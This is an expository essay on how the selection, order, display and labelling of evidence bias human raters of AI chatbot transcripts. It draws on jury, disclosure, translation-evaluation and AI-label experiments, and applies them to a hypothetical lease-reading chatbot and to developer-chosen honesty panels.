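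Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but receivers were often not sceptical enough about silence. Many of them believed that the withheld news was less bad than it was. Their stated beliefs matched their actions, so carelessness in choosing an action does not explain the result. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the amount they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

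Disclosure can therefore remain incomplete if people are not sceptical enough of silence. In the earlier example of four developers, if the public kept assuming that a silent developer had the average violation rate of 9%, the two worst developers would stay silent, and the public would underestimate their rates by an average of six percentage points.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when participants did not get repeated feedback, so people may still learn what to infer when information is withheld if they are corrected often enough. Enke's participants got only a few rounds of feedback, which told them the true average, and that average also depends on luck. Either way, a rater who never finds out what a missing log contained gets no feedback to learn from.

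### When weak opposing evidence backfires

An organiser who adds evidence from the other side to balance one-sided evidence can make matters worse. In four experiments, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, measured people's confidence after they had heard two sides of a dispute. A second case that weakly supported its own side when judged alone often increased confidence in the first side. This was more likely when the first case was stronger.

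McKenzie and colleagues attribute the reversal to the standard people apply. Listeners expect each side to give a biased summary that makes its position look as strong as possible, so they compare each case with a high reference point. Suppose listeners rate a case from 0 to 10 and expect at least 5 from any competent advocate. A defence case rated 3 contains some real support for the defendant, but it counts against him because it falls two points short of what they expected. The reference point can also move, which would explain why a weak case does more harm after a strong one.

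This reaction can be reasonable. If an advocate could choose his best evidence from a large file and produced something weak, the file probably holds nothing better. Milgrom's buyer reasons in much the same way about the data she isn't shown. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) also argue that the reversal happens because listeners treat evidence as something a speaker has chosen to present.

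Suspicion of advocates may not be the only cause. Medical Xpress (2011) reported an experiment by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which some participants read that a bill offering a $250 tax credit for hybrid and electric cars had passed the Senate. They thought it less likely that such cars would make up a fifth of the American fleet by 2025 than participants who had read nothing about the credit. Other people who saw the sentence about the credit on its own rated it as evidence in favour. No advocate appears in the example. The small credit may have drawn attention away from stronger reasons. If so, this is another case of people judging by the information they were shown.

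A packet of favorable evidence can mislead raters by including a token criticism. Suppose a developer sends a panel forty conversations in which its chatbot behaves honestly, plus one complaint about a trivial slip. Panel members who assume the complaint is the best that critics could find may be more confident in the chatbot than if they had seen only the conversations. That assumption would be wrong if the developer picked the complaint, or if the critics never had access to the logs.

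McKenzie and colleagues also found an exception. A weak case moved confidence in the intended direction when it was clear that the case was unbiased. This suggests that an organiser who has drawn one complaint at random from a file of 300 should tell the panel how it was chosen.

These results can be consistent with selection neglect, even though people who expect advocates to be biased are clearly thinking about how somebody chose the evidence. Both findings can hold if people discount a case they are shown but rarely imagine one that is missing. A weak defence makes them ask what a good one would have looked like, but when there is no defence, most of them don't ask until somebody prompts them.

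### From laboratory tasks to AI ratings

Participants in these experiments knew more about the missing evidence than many raters do. Brenner and colleagues reminded participants in every case that the jurors had seen more, and Enke explained the selection rule to participants and tested them on it. The laboratory results are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much raters neglect missing evidence when a packet includes no note about what was left out.

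Most participants in the legal experiments were students working for course credit, with nothing to gain from accuracy. Incentives alone do not seem to solve the problem, because Enke paid up to €18 for an accurate answer and still found neglect. Participants with better school grades neglected less, as did those who took longer, but the relationship with time was weak. If it is causal, participants would need about four extra minutes per task to go from full neglect to a correct answer, and the average task took 48 seconds, so telling raters to slow down is unlikely to achieve much.

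The effect of complexity is more worrying for AI evaluation, because a few awkward numbers were enough to increase neglect and a rater reading a long transcript has far more to process. Neglect may keep growing with the length and difficulty of the material, but this is a guess, since the experiments used a handful of numbers, a few paragraphs or some minutes of video.

The tasks also differ from a rater's. Brenner and colleagues asked participants to predict other people's votes, so they had a better-informed group to think about. A rater who gives her own verdict has no such group to remind her of what she hasn't seen. But if her instructions tell her to judge only the material provided, she makes no mistake by ignoring the rest. The error arises when the organiser presents her verdict as a judgement of the model.

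Enke's task is closer to what a panel does when it estimates how often a chatbot is honest. Suppose the developer chooses 40 conversations and the panel judges the chatbot honest in 38 of them. If the panel concludes that the chatbot is honest 95% of the time, it makes the same mistake as the participants who averaged the visible numbers.

The remedies may carry over less well than the bias, because participants in both experiments could work out roughly what was missing. They could infer the unseen lawyer's arguments from the background, and they knew the average of the hidden numbers. In the lease case, a form could ask, "The log of the chatbot's actions is not attached. Would you expect it to support the claim that the chatbot read the whole document, or to count against it?" This would make raters think about the log, but nothing in the conversation reveals that the chatbot opened only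 twenty pages, so they could become less certain without becoming more accurate.

A rater who knows that evidence is missing might also overcorrect for it. Brenner and colleagues cite several studies in which people evaluated objects described by a list of attributes and marked down those with an attribute missing, as if the missing value were below average. Raters comparing two chatbots might likewise mark down the one that comes without a log, which would be fair only if its developer had withheld an embarrassing log.

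## What jury experiments show about inadmissible evidence, order and camera angle

Raters can also give weight to information that should not count. For example, the packet might include the note about the chatbot's good law exam score, and the organiser might then ask the panel to ignore it. Courts have this problem whenever a witness mentions something that the rules of evidence exclude. The judge usually tells the jury to disregard it. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested such instructions on mock jurors, experiment participants who give a verdict on a simulated or summarised trial. In related experiments, researchers kept the facts the same but changed their order or how a camera showed them.

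### Telling jurors to ignore evidence

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and instructing jurors to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. The remaining effect was small on average but appeared reliably, whichever side the evidence favoured.

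The average combines very different results. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, lists 33 published studies in which mock jurors sometimes followed the instruction, sometimes ignored it and sometimes did the reverse. In a 1959 study of a car accident case, jurors awarded more damages after the judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance. Psychologists have two main explanations for such reversals. Trying to suppress a thought can bring it to mind more often, and people may resist an instruction that they feel restricts their freedom to decide.

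A recent experiment gives an idea of the sizes involved. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, recruited 1,432 Americans online. Most of them judged an employee charged with stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe, after listening to about five minutes of evidence with six points for each side. Some also heard about an illegal phone tap in which he admitted the theft. The odds in the paper imply these conviction rates:

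| What mock jurors heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No phone tap | 56% |
| Phone tap, no instruction | 94% |
| Phone tap, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Phone tap, and an explanation that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Phone tap, and a request to make an effort because disregarding it is difficult | 75% |
| Phone tap, and a $0.50 bonus for matching the majority of jurors who had not heard it | 75% |

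The phone tap added 38 percentage points. The plain instruction removed about a third of that increase, and the two most effective versions removed about half. These fractions are rough because the researchers recruited the groups in separate waves, so the participants may have differed.

The same researchers also expected the defendant's criminal past to bias jurors. They tried five versions, from a colleague's mention of an old conviction to a police officer's report of a theft on the same premises, and none significantly changed the conviction rate. Some evidence that courts exclude may therefore do little harm. The phone tap was different because it contained a confession, which is strong evidence of guilt however the police obtained it. Jurors who broke the rule by using it weren't necessarily reasoning badly about what had happened.

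### Why the reason for exclusion matters

*Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), one of the studies on Sklansky's list, compared two reasons for excluding a wiretap recording. Some mock jurors learned that the recording was unreliable, and others that the police had obtained it illegally. Sklansky reports that jurors followed the instruction to disregard the recording when it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when it was illegal.

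Steblay and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. Inadmissible evidence against the defendant kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said it was illegally obtained than when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. In a 1995 experiment by Pickel, however, jurors disregarded a prior conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal rule.

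These results make sense if jurors mainly want to reach the correct verdict. Learning that a recording is unreliable gives them a reason to change their minds about what happened, while learning that the police lacked a warrant does not. So an organiser who wants a panel to disregard the chatbot's law exam score might do better to explain that the exam did not test whether the chatbot reads documents than to say that the study's rules exclude exam scores. It would be harder to get members to disregard a genuine action log that had been shown to them without the user's consent, because they would still know what the chatbot had done and would have good reason to think that ignoring the log made their verdict less accurate.

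Jurors may also disregard evidence if they distrust the person who introduced it. Fein and colleagues found in 1997 that when a defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for raising inadmissible evidence, mock jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never heard it.

Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to combine such remedies. Their participants read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and they learned that he had an old conviction. The researchers tested four additions to the trial:

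- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it.

In the first study, 322 people each received one of the 16 possible combinations. Only the combination of all four additions had a significant effect. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48% with no additions to 60% with all four. This is weak evidence, because 15 separate effects could have reached significance and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Even if none of the additions did anything, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one effect reaching significance at the usual 5% threshold.

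The second study, with 624 new participants, compared the full package with a judge's instruction alone, no objection, and a trial with no mention of the conviction. The rates of guilty verdicts did not differ significantly across the four conditions (p = 0.37, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 37% of the time). The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the full package, but this difference was significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049), which ignores differences opposite to the predicted direction.

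The old conviction had no detectable effect in this study either, so the package had no measurable bias to remove. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than those who had never heard of the conviction. If that difference is real, the package made jurors more lenient than they would have been without hearing of the conviction, instead of restoring their original verdict. It included a lawyer's argument that the prosecution's case was weak, which may explain why. A warning to raters that a developer may have slipped in flattering material could similarly lower their ratings of everything in the packet.

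### The case for instructions

Sklansky thinks that telling jurors to disregard evidence probably works, although imperfectly, and that people have misread the experiments. Many judges and legal scholars regard such instructions as useless.

He first argues that jurors only have to avoid relying on the evidence, as judges do whenever a legal rule determines which facts count. They do not have to forget it. He also objects that some researchers measure success by comparing jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither, which he likens to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. That comparison tests whether the instruction removes the evidence's entire effect, so it can miss a partial reduction.

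In the phone-tap experiment, the conviction rate after a plain instruction was 82%. The instruction looks like a failure compared with the 56% rate among jurors who never heard the recording, but fairly useful compared with the 94% rate among jurors who heard it without an instruction.

Sklansky finds other weaknesses in the studies. Most did not let jurors deliberate. Some used instructions that made little sense, such as telling jurors to ignore what an officer saw because his stakeout "did not legally extend" to the defendant. Others treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that an instruction had no effect, which a small sample cannot show. He also suspects that psychologists were more willing to publish studies in which instructions failed, and he shows that later papers misreported at least one success. In a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, an instruction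 eliminated the effect of a prior conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later papers described the results as mixed or said that the instruction had not worked.

The data support his modest claim that instructions usually reduce the influence of inadmissible evidence. Steblay and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, although they had expected instructions to fail. It is less clear how much of the remaining influence better instructions could remove, because Sandberg and colleagues' package had so little bias to reduce, and even a cash bonus only halved the phone tap's effect.

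A judge cannot take back what a witness has said, so a partial remedy is better than none. An organiser preparing a packet can usually remove the exam score before anyone reads it, so the right comparison for that decision is with people who never saw the material. In the phone-tap experiment, jurors who heard the recording and were given the plain instruction were still 26 percentage points more likely to convict than those who had not heard the recording.

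People cannot reliably tell whether inadmissible evidence influenced them. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 students a videotaped murder trial that included inadmissible evidence for conviction, inadmissible evidence for acquittal, or no inadmissible evidence. Only the evidence for acquittal changed the conviction rate, but the students who heard it thought it had not influenced them. Those who heard the evidence for conviction thought it had.

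### The same facts in a different order

Jurors may find it hard to disregard a piece of evidence if they don't weigh each piece separately. According to the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, jurors build a story that explains the evidence, then choose the verdict that fits it best. The story also affects how they understand new evidence. Sklansky points out that jurors must revise their stories throughout a trial anyway, so the model does not prove that they are unable to disregard a piece of evidence.

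The model implies that evidence is more persuasive when it is easy to turn into a story. Pennington and Hastie (1988) tested this in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* with 130 students, who listened to a summary of a murder trial. The researchers arranged each side's evidence either in story order, which followed the events as they happened, or in witness order, which followed the testimony as given in court and so scattered parts of the story among witnesses.

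| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defence's was. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was similar whichever order they used.

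A curator could create a similar imbalance even with a complete and accurate packet. In the lease case, he could present the chatbot's side as a sequence of events in which the user uploads the file, the file reader wrongly reports that twenty pages are the whole document, and the chatbot reads all twenty and answers. He could scatter the evidence against the chatbot across an appendix, with the page count in one table and the fee clause in another. The jury research did not test this on raters, but the murder trial shows that the arrangement of evidence alone can matter a great deal.

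Earlier research on trials gave mixed answers about whether it helps a side to go first or last. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, ran two studies with 221 and 332 participants, using another version of the case about the stolen money. They compared orders that put one side's evidence first with a balanced order that alternated between the sides. In both studies, later evidence had more influence on the verdict.

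This seems to conflict with evidence that people interpret new information to suit the side they already favour. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo studied this tendency, which they call predecisional distortion, in 2001. As Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes, they gave 126 students documents from a civil case and 122 students documents from a criminal case. As they read, participants noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured. They had watched a 20-minute video for jurors that warned against hasty conclusions, but 75% still showed some distortion. Among 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse, 85% showed some distortion, and it was about twice as large as the students'.

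Engel, Glöckner and Timme also asked some participants halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards, but stating a leaning did not alter the effect of order. The other participants had probably formed leanings too without being asked, so this doesn't show that leanings are harmless. The two findings are compatible, since a juror may read later evidence in a way that favours her first impression and still give that evidence more weight than earlier evidence, perhaps because she remembers it better. The verdict then depends on which effect is stronger.

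When a panel reads a long transcript, the two effects could push its judgement in opposite directions. A friendly and competent opening might lead members to excuse a doubtful claim halfway through, and they might give too much weight to an apology at the end.

### Camera angle and playback speed

Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues showed that camera position can influence the verdict even when everyone can watch a recording of what happened. For *Videotaped Confessions* (1986), Lassiter and Irvine filmed a staged confession to shoplifting from three positions at once. One camera showed mainly the suspect, another mainly the detective, and the third showed both equally. Viewers thought the detective had put the least pressure on the suspect when they saw mainly the suspect, and the most when they saw mainly the detective.

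The researchers think this happens because people tend to attribute events to whatever they are looking at. A viewer who sees only the suspect focuses on his decision to confess and pays less attention to the questions that pushed him towards it. In later experiments with simulated trials, Lassiter and colleagues found that camera position also changed verdicts. Experienced judges and police officers showed the bias too. Recordings that showed the suspect and the interrogator equally led to judgements close to those of people who had only heard the confession or read a transcript.

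Playback speed affects whether viewers think someone acted on purpose, another judgement that matters in court. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 participants, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the act was more intentional than people who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, showing both speeds reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

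The display of an AI transcript, like a camera angle, can make one participant more prominent than the others. If an interface prints everything the chatbot wrote but hides the file reader's messages behind a link, raters mainly see the chatbot and may blame it for a mistake that began elsewhere. A log can also spread two seconds of automatic activity over three pages of numbered steps. Raters might then see more deliberation than there was, as viewers of slow-motion video did. Both parallels are guesses, because the experiments were about people on video, and raters may think differently about how a machine forms an intention.

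### From mock juries to panels judging transcripts

Comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how the two groups reason, according to Sklansky, although lawyers often object that mock jurors are students with nothing at stake. That objection matters less for AI panels, because their raters don't decide real cases either. The five-minute case summaries used in the experiments are also closer in length to the transcripts raters read than to a trial lasting several days.

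The cases may be less representative. Researchers usually choose an ambiguous case so that verdicts can move in either direction. The phone-tap case was fairly evenly balanced, with a 56% conviction rate without the tap. If most of a panel's forty conversations are clearly honest or clearly dishonest, a change in order or display may alter few verdicts, mostly on the hardest cases. Participants in Engel, Glöckner and Timme's studies also saw each piece of evidence only once. Raters who can scroll back might depend less on what they read last.

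Most mock jurors choose between guilty and not guilty, while raters often use a scale. A scale can record small changes of opinion that would not alter a verdict, but it does not remove the effect of order. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues in which Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training read simplified versions of six real cases and rated guilt from 1 to 10. Their ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last. Asking them for a rating halfway through also changed their final rating. A form that asks raters to score each turn of a conversation before giving an overall score could have a similar effect.

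Bessis and colleagues gave the same cases to two language models. The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings but had less effect on GPT-5.2's. Changing the prompt did not reliably remove the bias from either model.

Instructions to disregard evidence may work less well on ratings than on verdicts. In a 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer, mock jurors who deliberated changed their verdicts in response to such an instruction, but not their beliefs about the defendant. A juror can comply by voting to acquit a man she thinks is guilty. A rater can't do the same when she has to say how honest she thinks a chatbot is, because she is reporting her belief. The instruction may work better if raters are asked what the admissible evidence supports.

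Deliberation seems to help people follow instructions. Kerwin and Shaffer found that an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated and only partly for those who did not. Researchers who observed mock juries heard members remind one another to set such evidence aside. Steblay and colleagues' results also suggest that deliberation helps, although only four of their tests measured verdicts after deliberation. Most raters work alone, so they lack this help.

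Group discussion is less promising for correcting the effects of order and display. Jurors can remind one another to ignore the phone tap because the judge has told them to. But if all the members of a panel have read the same conversation in the same layout, they don't know how it would have looked in another, so they can't raise the problem.

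## How surrounding context changes ratings of AI text

Ratings of AI text depend on what surrounds the text in the packet, much as mock jurors' verdicts depended on order and camera angle. Some of this context is relevant, like the lease, and some only biases raters, like irrelevant evidence in a trial. Scores alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, because both can raise or lower a rating. Context is relevant if it should change a careful rater's answer to the question on the form, so the same item can inform the answer to one question and bias the answer to another.

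### Single sentences and whole articles

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system for translating Chinese news into English had reached human parity. Bilingual crowd workers had scored its translations one sentence at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly from those for a professional translator's work.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* by taking the same translations and varying how much raters saw. They hired professional translators to choose the better of the human and machine versions, or to call a tie. The raters judged some sentences in isolation and some whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another saw only the English and judged which read better. The counts in the paper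 imply these rounded shares:

| Question | What raters saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Single sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Whole article | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When the professionals judged single sentences for meaning, their preference for the machine translation was not statistically significant, so they distinguished the two versions no better than the crowd workers had. When they judged whole articles for meaning, they significantly preferred the human translation. They preferred the human translation for fluency in both cases. A rough test that treats every vote as independent suggests that the shift in preference between sentences and articles is unlikely to be chance for meaning (p ≈ 0.01), while the smaller shift for fluency could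 be (p ≈ 0.16).

Raters who saw whole articles could notice errors that were not visible in any single sentence. One article described an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these names has little reason to object, but a reader of the whole article might think it describes three apps.

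Läubli and colleagues used different raters and a different form from Hassan and colleagues, but their own sentence test also produced a statistical tie, so those changes probably don't explain the result. The study was small, with four raters for each question, and the raters agreed only weakly. It still shows a general weakness in claims of parity. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a significant difference. Raters are less likely to find a difference when they aren't shown the material that would reveal it, so a developer who hopes for a tie benefits from showing them less.

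Translation researchers have since added the missing context by showing raters the full document while they score it one segment at a time. They settled on this approach after early attempts to give each document a single score produced low agreement between raters. Two such methods are now de facto gold standards in the field's main evaluation campaigns, according to *Beyond Prompts* (2026). In both, raters mark the errors in a translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, they also classify each error by type and severity, and a formula converts these labels into a score. In Error Span Annotation, raters give a score from 0 to 100, using the marked errors as a guide.

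In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether surrounding context affects translation scores. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings of English–Korean translations using Error Span Annotation. They saw each segment alone, in a document translated by one system, or in a patchwork document with segments from several systems. Average scores were 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for single-system documents and 86.9 for patchwork documents. The patchwork documents should have scored lower than the single-system ones, because names and tone could change from one segment to the next.

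The inconsistency was easy to see when three raters compared matched passages. Asked which one read like the work of a single translator, they picked the consistent passage in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the form is at fault because each score belongs to one segment, which leaves raters nowhere to record a problem between segments. The study covered one language pair and one method, but other forms could have the same flaw. If a panel scores every turn of a conversation separately, a chatbot that contradicts itself between the third turn and the ninth might lose no points for it.

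### Who is asking and why

How well a chatbot's answer suits a user can also depend on facts about her that are missing from her question. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that discusses antioxidants and alertness may suit a healthy reader but be unacceptable for one with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied such questions using 3,580 queries sampled from five datasets for testing language models. A model classified 76% of the queries as open-ended and about 18% as missing essential information.

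They built the context as a short imaginary interview with the user:

1. Three language models judged whether each query needed more context. All three said yes for 1,881 queries.
2. The models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, such as "Do you have hypertension?", with a list of possible answers to each.
3. The researchers took one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models considered important.
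4. GPT-4o picked one answer to every question, so that together the answers described a consistent user.

Human raters then compared answers from three pairs of models, with 100 queries per pair and three raters per comparison. In the first condition, raters saw only the query and two answers. In the second, they also saw the interview, which the models had not received. In the third, the models received the interview too, before writing their answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model first. The remaining comparisons were ties.

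| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Malaviya and colleagues warn that context can reverse a ranking because the winner changed in the first and third pairs. But human raters reversed these rankings only when the models had also received the context and written new answers. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 won because they made better use of the context. When only the raters saw the context, the winner stayed the same in all three pairs, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 percentage points to 9 and ties became more common. Language models acting as judges in that condition reversed all three results. With 100 queries per pair, smaller changes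 could be due to chance.

Context also seemed to make raters agree more. Without context, the average share of the three raters who chose the most popular option ranged from 66% to 71% across the pairs. It was 71% to 75% when raters had the interview, and 74% to 76% when the models had it too. These gains are larger than they look, because three people choosing at random between two answers and a tie would score about 63%. However, only one of the six increases was statistically significant, the rise from 66% to 75% for Claude and Llama when both raters and models had the context.

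Unlike the other raters, those with context also marked whether each answer satisfied each point in the interview before giving an overall preference. This checklist could have raised agreement by itself, by giving them all the same criteria. It may also help explain why they less often justified their choices by style, tone or length. The experiment therefore supports giving raters context together with a checklist, but it doesn't show how much effect context alone would have.

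The context was also invented. The original user's reasons for asking about coffee were unknown, so the raters judged how well each answer would serve a plausible user, who might not resemble the real one.

### Citations beside an answer

A citation is useful context if it leads the rater to evidence for a claim, but a rater who doesn't check the source has only the impression that evidence exists.

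Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes for *Search Arena*, a section of the Arena website where visitors compare chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers used a language model to sort the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula.

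Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either kind, an answer that led by one unit on the study's normalised scale would have about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Contradictory citations had no significant association with votes. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have had other qualities that voters liked.

Experiments provide stronger evidence that citations themselves raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. They randomly assigned participants to see answers with no references, valid references, or references that were broken or invented. References increased trust, and invalid ones did so as much as valid ones, even though participants could click on them.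 The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Even random citations raised trust. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, perhaps because checking exposes bad citations or because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

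Suppose the chatbot in the lease case had added "see clause 14" to its claim that there was no fee. The panel might well trust the answer more, even if clause 14 is about parking. A curator could prevent this by printing clause 14 beside the answer, so that raters can check it, or by removing the citation. Removing it would be unfair to a chatbot that cites correctly.

Other cues shown beside an answer can have similar effects. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but picked the number at random. Trust was higher when the figure was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%. The bias came from the information shown to participants, who had no way of knowing that the number was meaningless and so reasonably gave it some weight.

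### Labels that say who wrote the text

Researchers can measure the effect of a source label by swapping it while keeping the text the same. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, with crowd workers who compared human and AI versions of rephrased paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts. Haverals and Martin (2025) used the same design in *The human-authorship halo*. Their 556 participants compared retellings of a short anecdote by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's versions, and chose which better matched each intended style.

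| Task | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| Summaries | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| Persuasion | 51% | 36% | 68% |
| Literary style | 55% | 48% | 62% |

Without labels, participants slightly preferred the AI text in every task. With correct labels, they preferred the human text. With swapped labels, they preferred the AI text by a wider margin than without labels. Compared with correct labels, swapped labels raised the AI text's share of preferences by more than 30 percentage points in each of Zhu and colleagues' tasks and by about 14 in the literary task. Part of the effect in the literary task may come from Queneau's fame, since the label named him. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels, but only on language models.

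For the rephrasing task, this is a bias. Raters were judging which paragraph was more readable and could read both, so they didn't need to know who wrote each one. The same label could be legitimate evidence when raters are judging whether a claim is true and cannot check it. For example, a rater who knows that a system often invents facts should trust its unsupported statements less.

AI labels do not always lower ratings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of British adults, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. It also cites earlier experiments in which a label had no significant effect on perceived credibility or quality. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted identical information less when they believed that AI had produced it, but this result did not hold in one of the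 robustness checks.

The other items that raters see alongside an output may explain some of the disagreement. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed that the set included both AI-written and human-written profiles. If the same applies to chatbot answers, an "AI" label should matter little on the honesty panel, where every answer comes from a chatbot, and more in an evaluation that mixes chatbots' answers with people's.

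Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. The same paper describes an "implied truth effect", in which readers find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry warnings, even after researchers explain how they assigned the warnings. If a curator marks three of the forty transcripts "contains a known error", the panel may assume that someone has checked the other thirty-seven.

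### Information about the speaker

Raters who decide whether a post is offensive often see only its words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that markers of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the pattern and were up to two times more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

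A rater who doesn't know which dialect she is reading may misunderstand it, because a word that is rude in one variety of English may be ordinary in another. But annotators might also have labelled less text offensive because they did not want to seem prejudiced, so the drop alone does not prove that the new labels were more accurate. Comparing them with the judgements of people who speak the dialect would help to settle this.

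Ratings also vary with raters' own beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Different groups can therefore rate the same material differently, even when shown the same information, so someone who tells raters the speaker's dialect still has to decide which raters to ask.

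### Deciding what belongs in the packet

A curator can't avoid these effects by showing raters only the output, because someone who rates an answer about coffee still has to imagine who asked. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o's answers favoured certain users even when the query gave no context. Another model rated these default answers as more relevant to people from Western cultures, people with higher incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings on a small sample of queries correlated moderately with the model's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28). If this pattern is real, ratings without context favour models whose default answers suit the kind of user the rater imagines.

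Showing raters all the context doesn't solve the problem. The Korean translation study shows that raters may have no place to record what they learn from extra context, and Enke's experiments suggest that people are more likely to forget what is missing when the material is more complicated. The best amount of context is also unknown. Malaviya and colleagues used up to ten follow-up questions per query and did not test how their results would change with fewer.

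The right amount of context also depends on the question raters are asked. *Context Does Matter* (2024) asked crowd workers to judge replies from a film-recommendation system while varying how much of the preceding conversation they saw. Workers who judged whether a reply was relevant saw only what came before it. Those who judged whether it was useful also saw the user's next message, because a user can dislike a film that fits the request. Raters in the lease case should likewise see the thank-you message if they are asked whether the user was satisfied.

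For their interviews, Malaviya and colleagues require each follow-up question to be salient, meaning important enough to the query to deserve an answer, and actionable, meaning that its answer would change what a good response looks like. The list of possible answers has to be realistic, complete and diverse enough that each answer would call for a different response. When they asked people to check a sample, a majority of them judged about 76% of the questions important and about 75% of the answer lists complete.

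The actionable criterion is easy to adapt to other packets. A curator can ask whether the rating should have been different if a given fact had been different. In the lease case, the log passes this test, but the law exam score does not.

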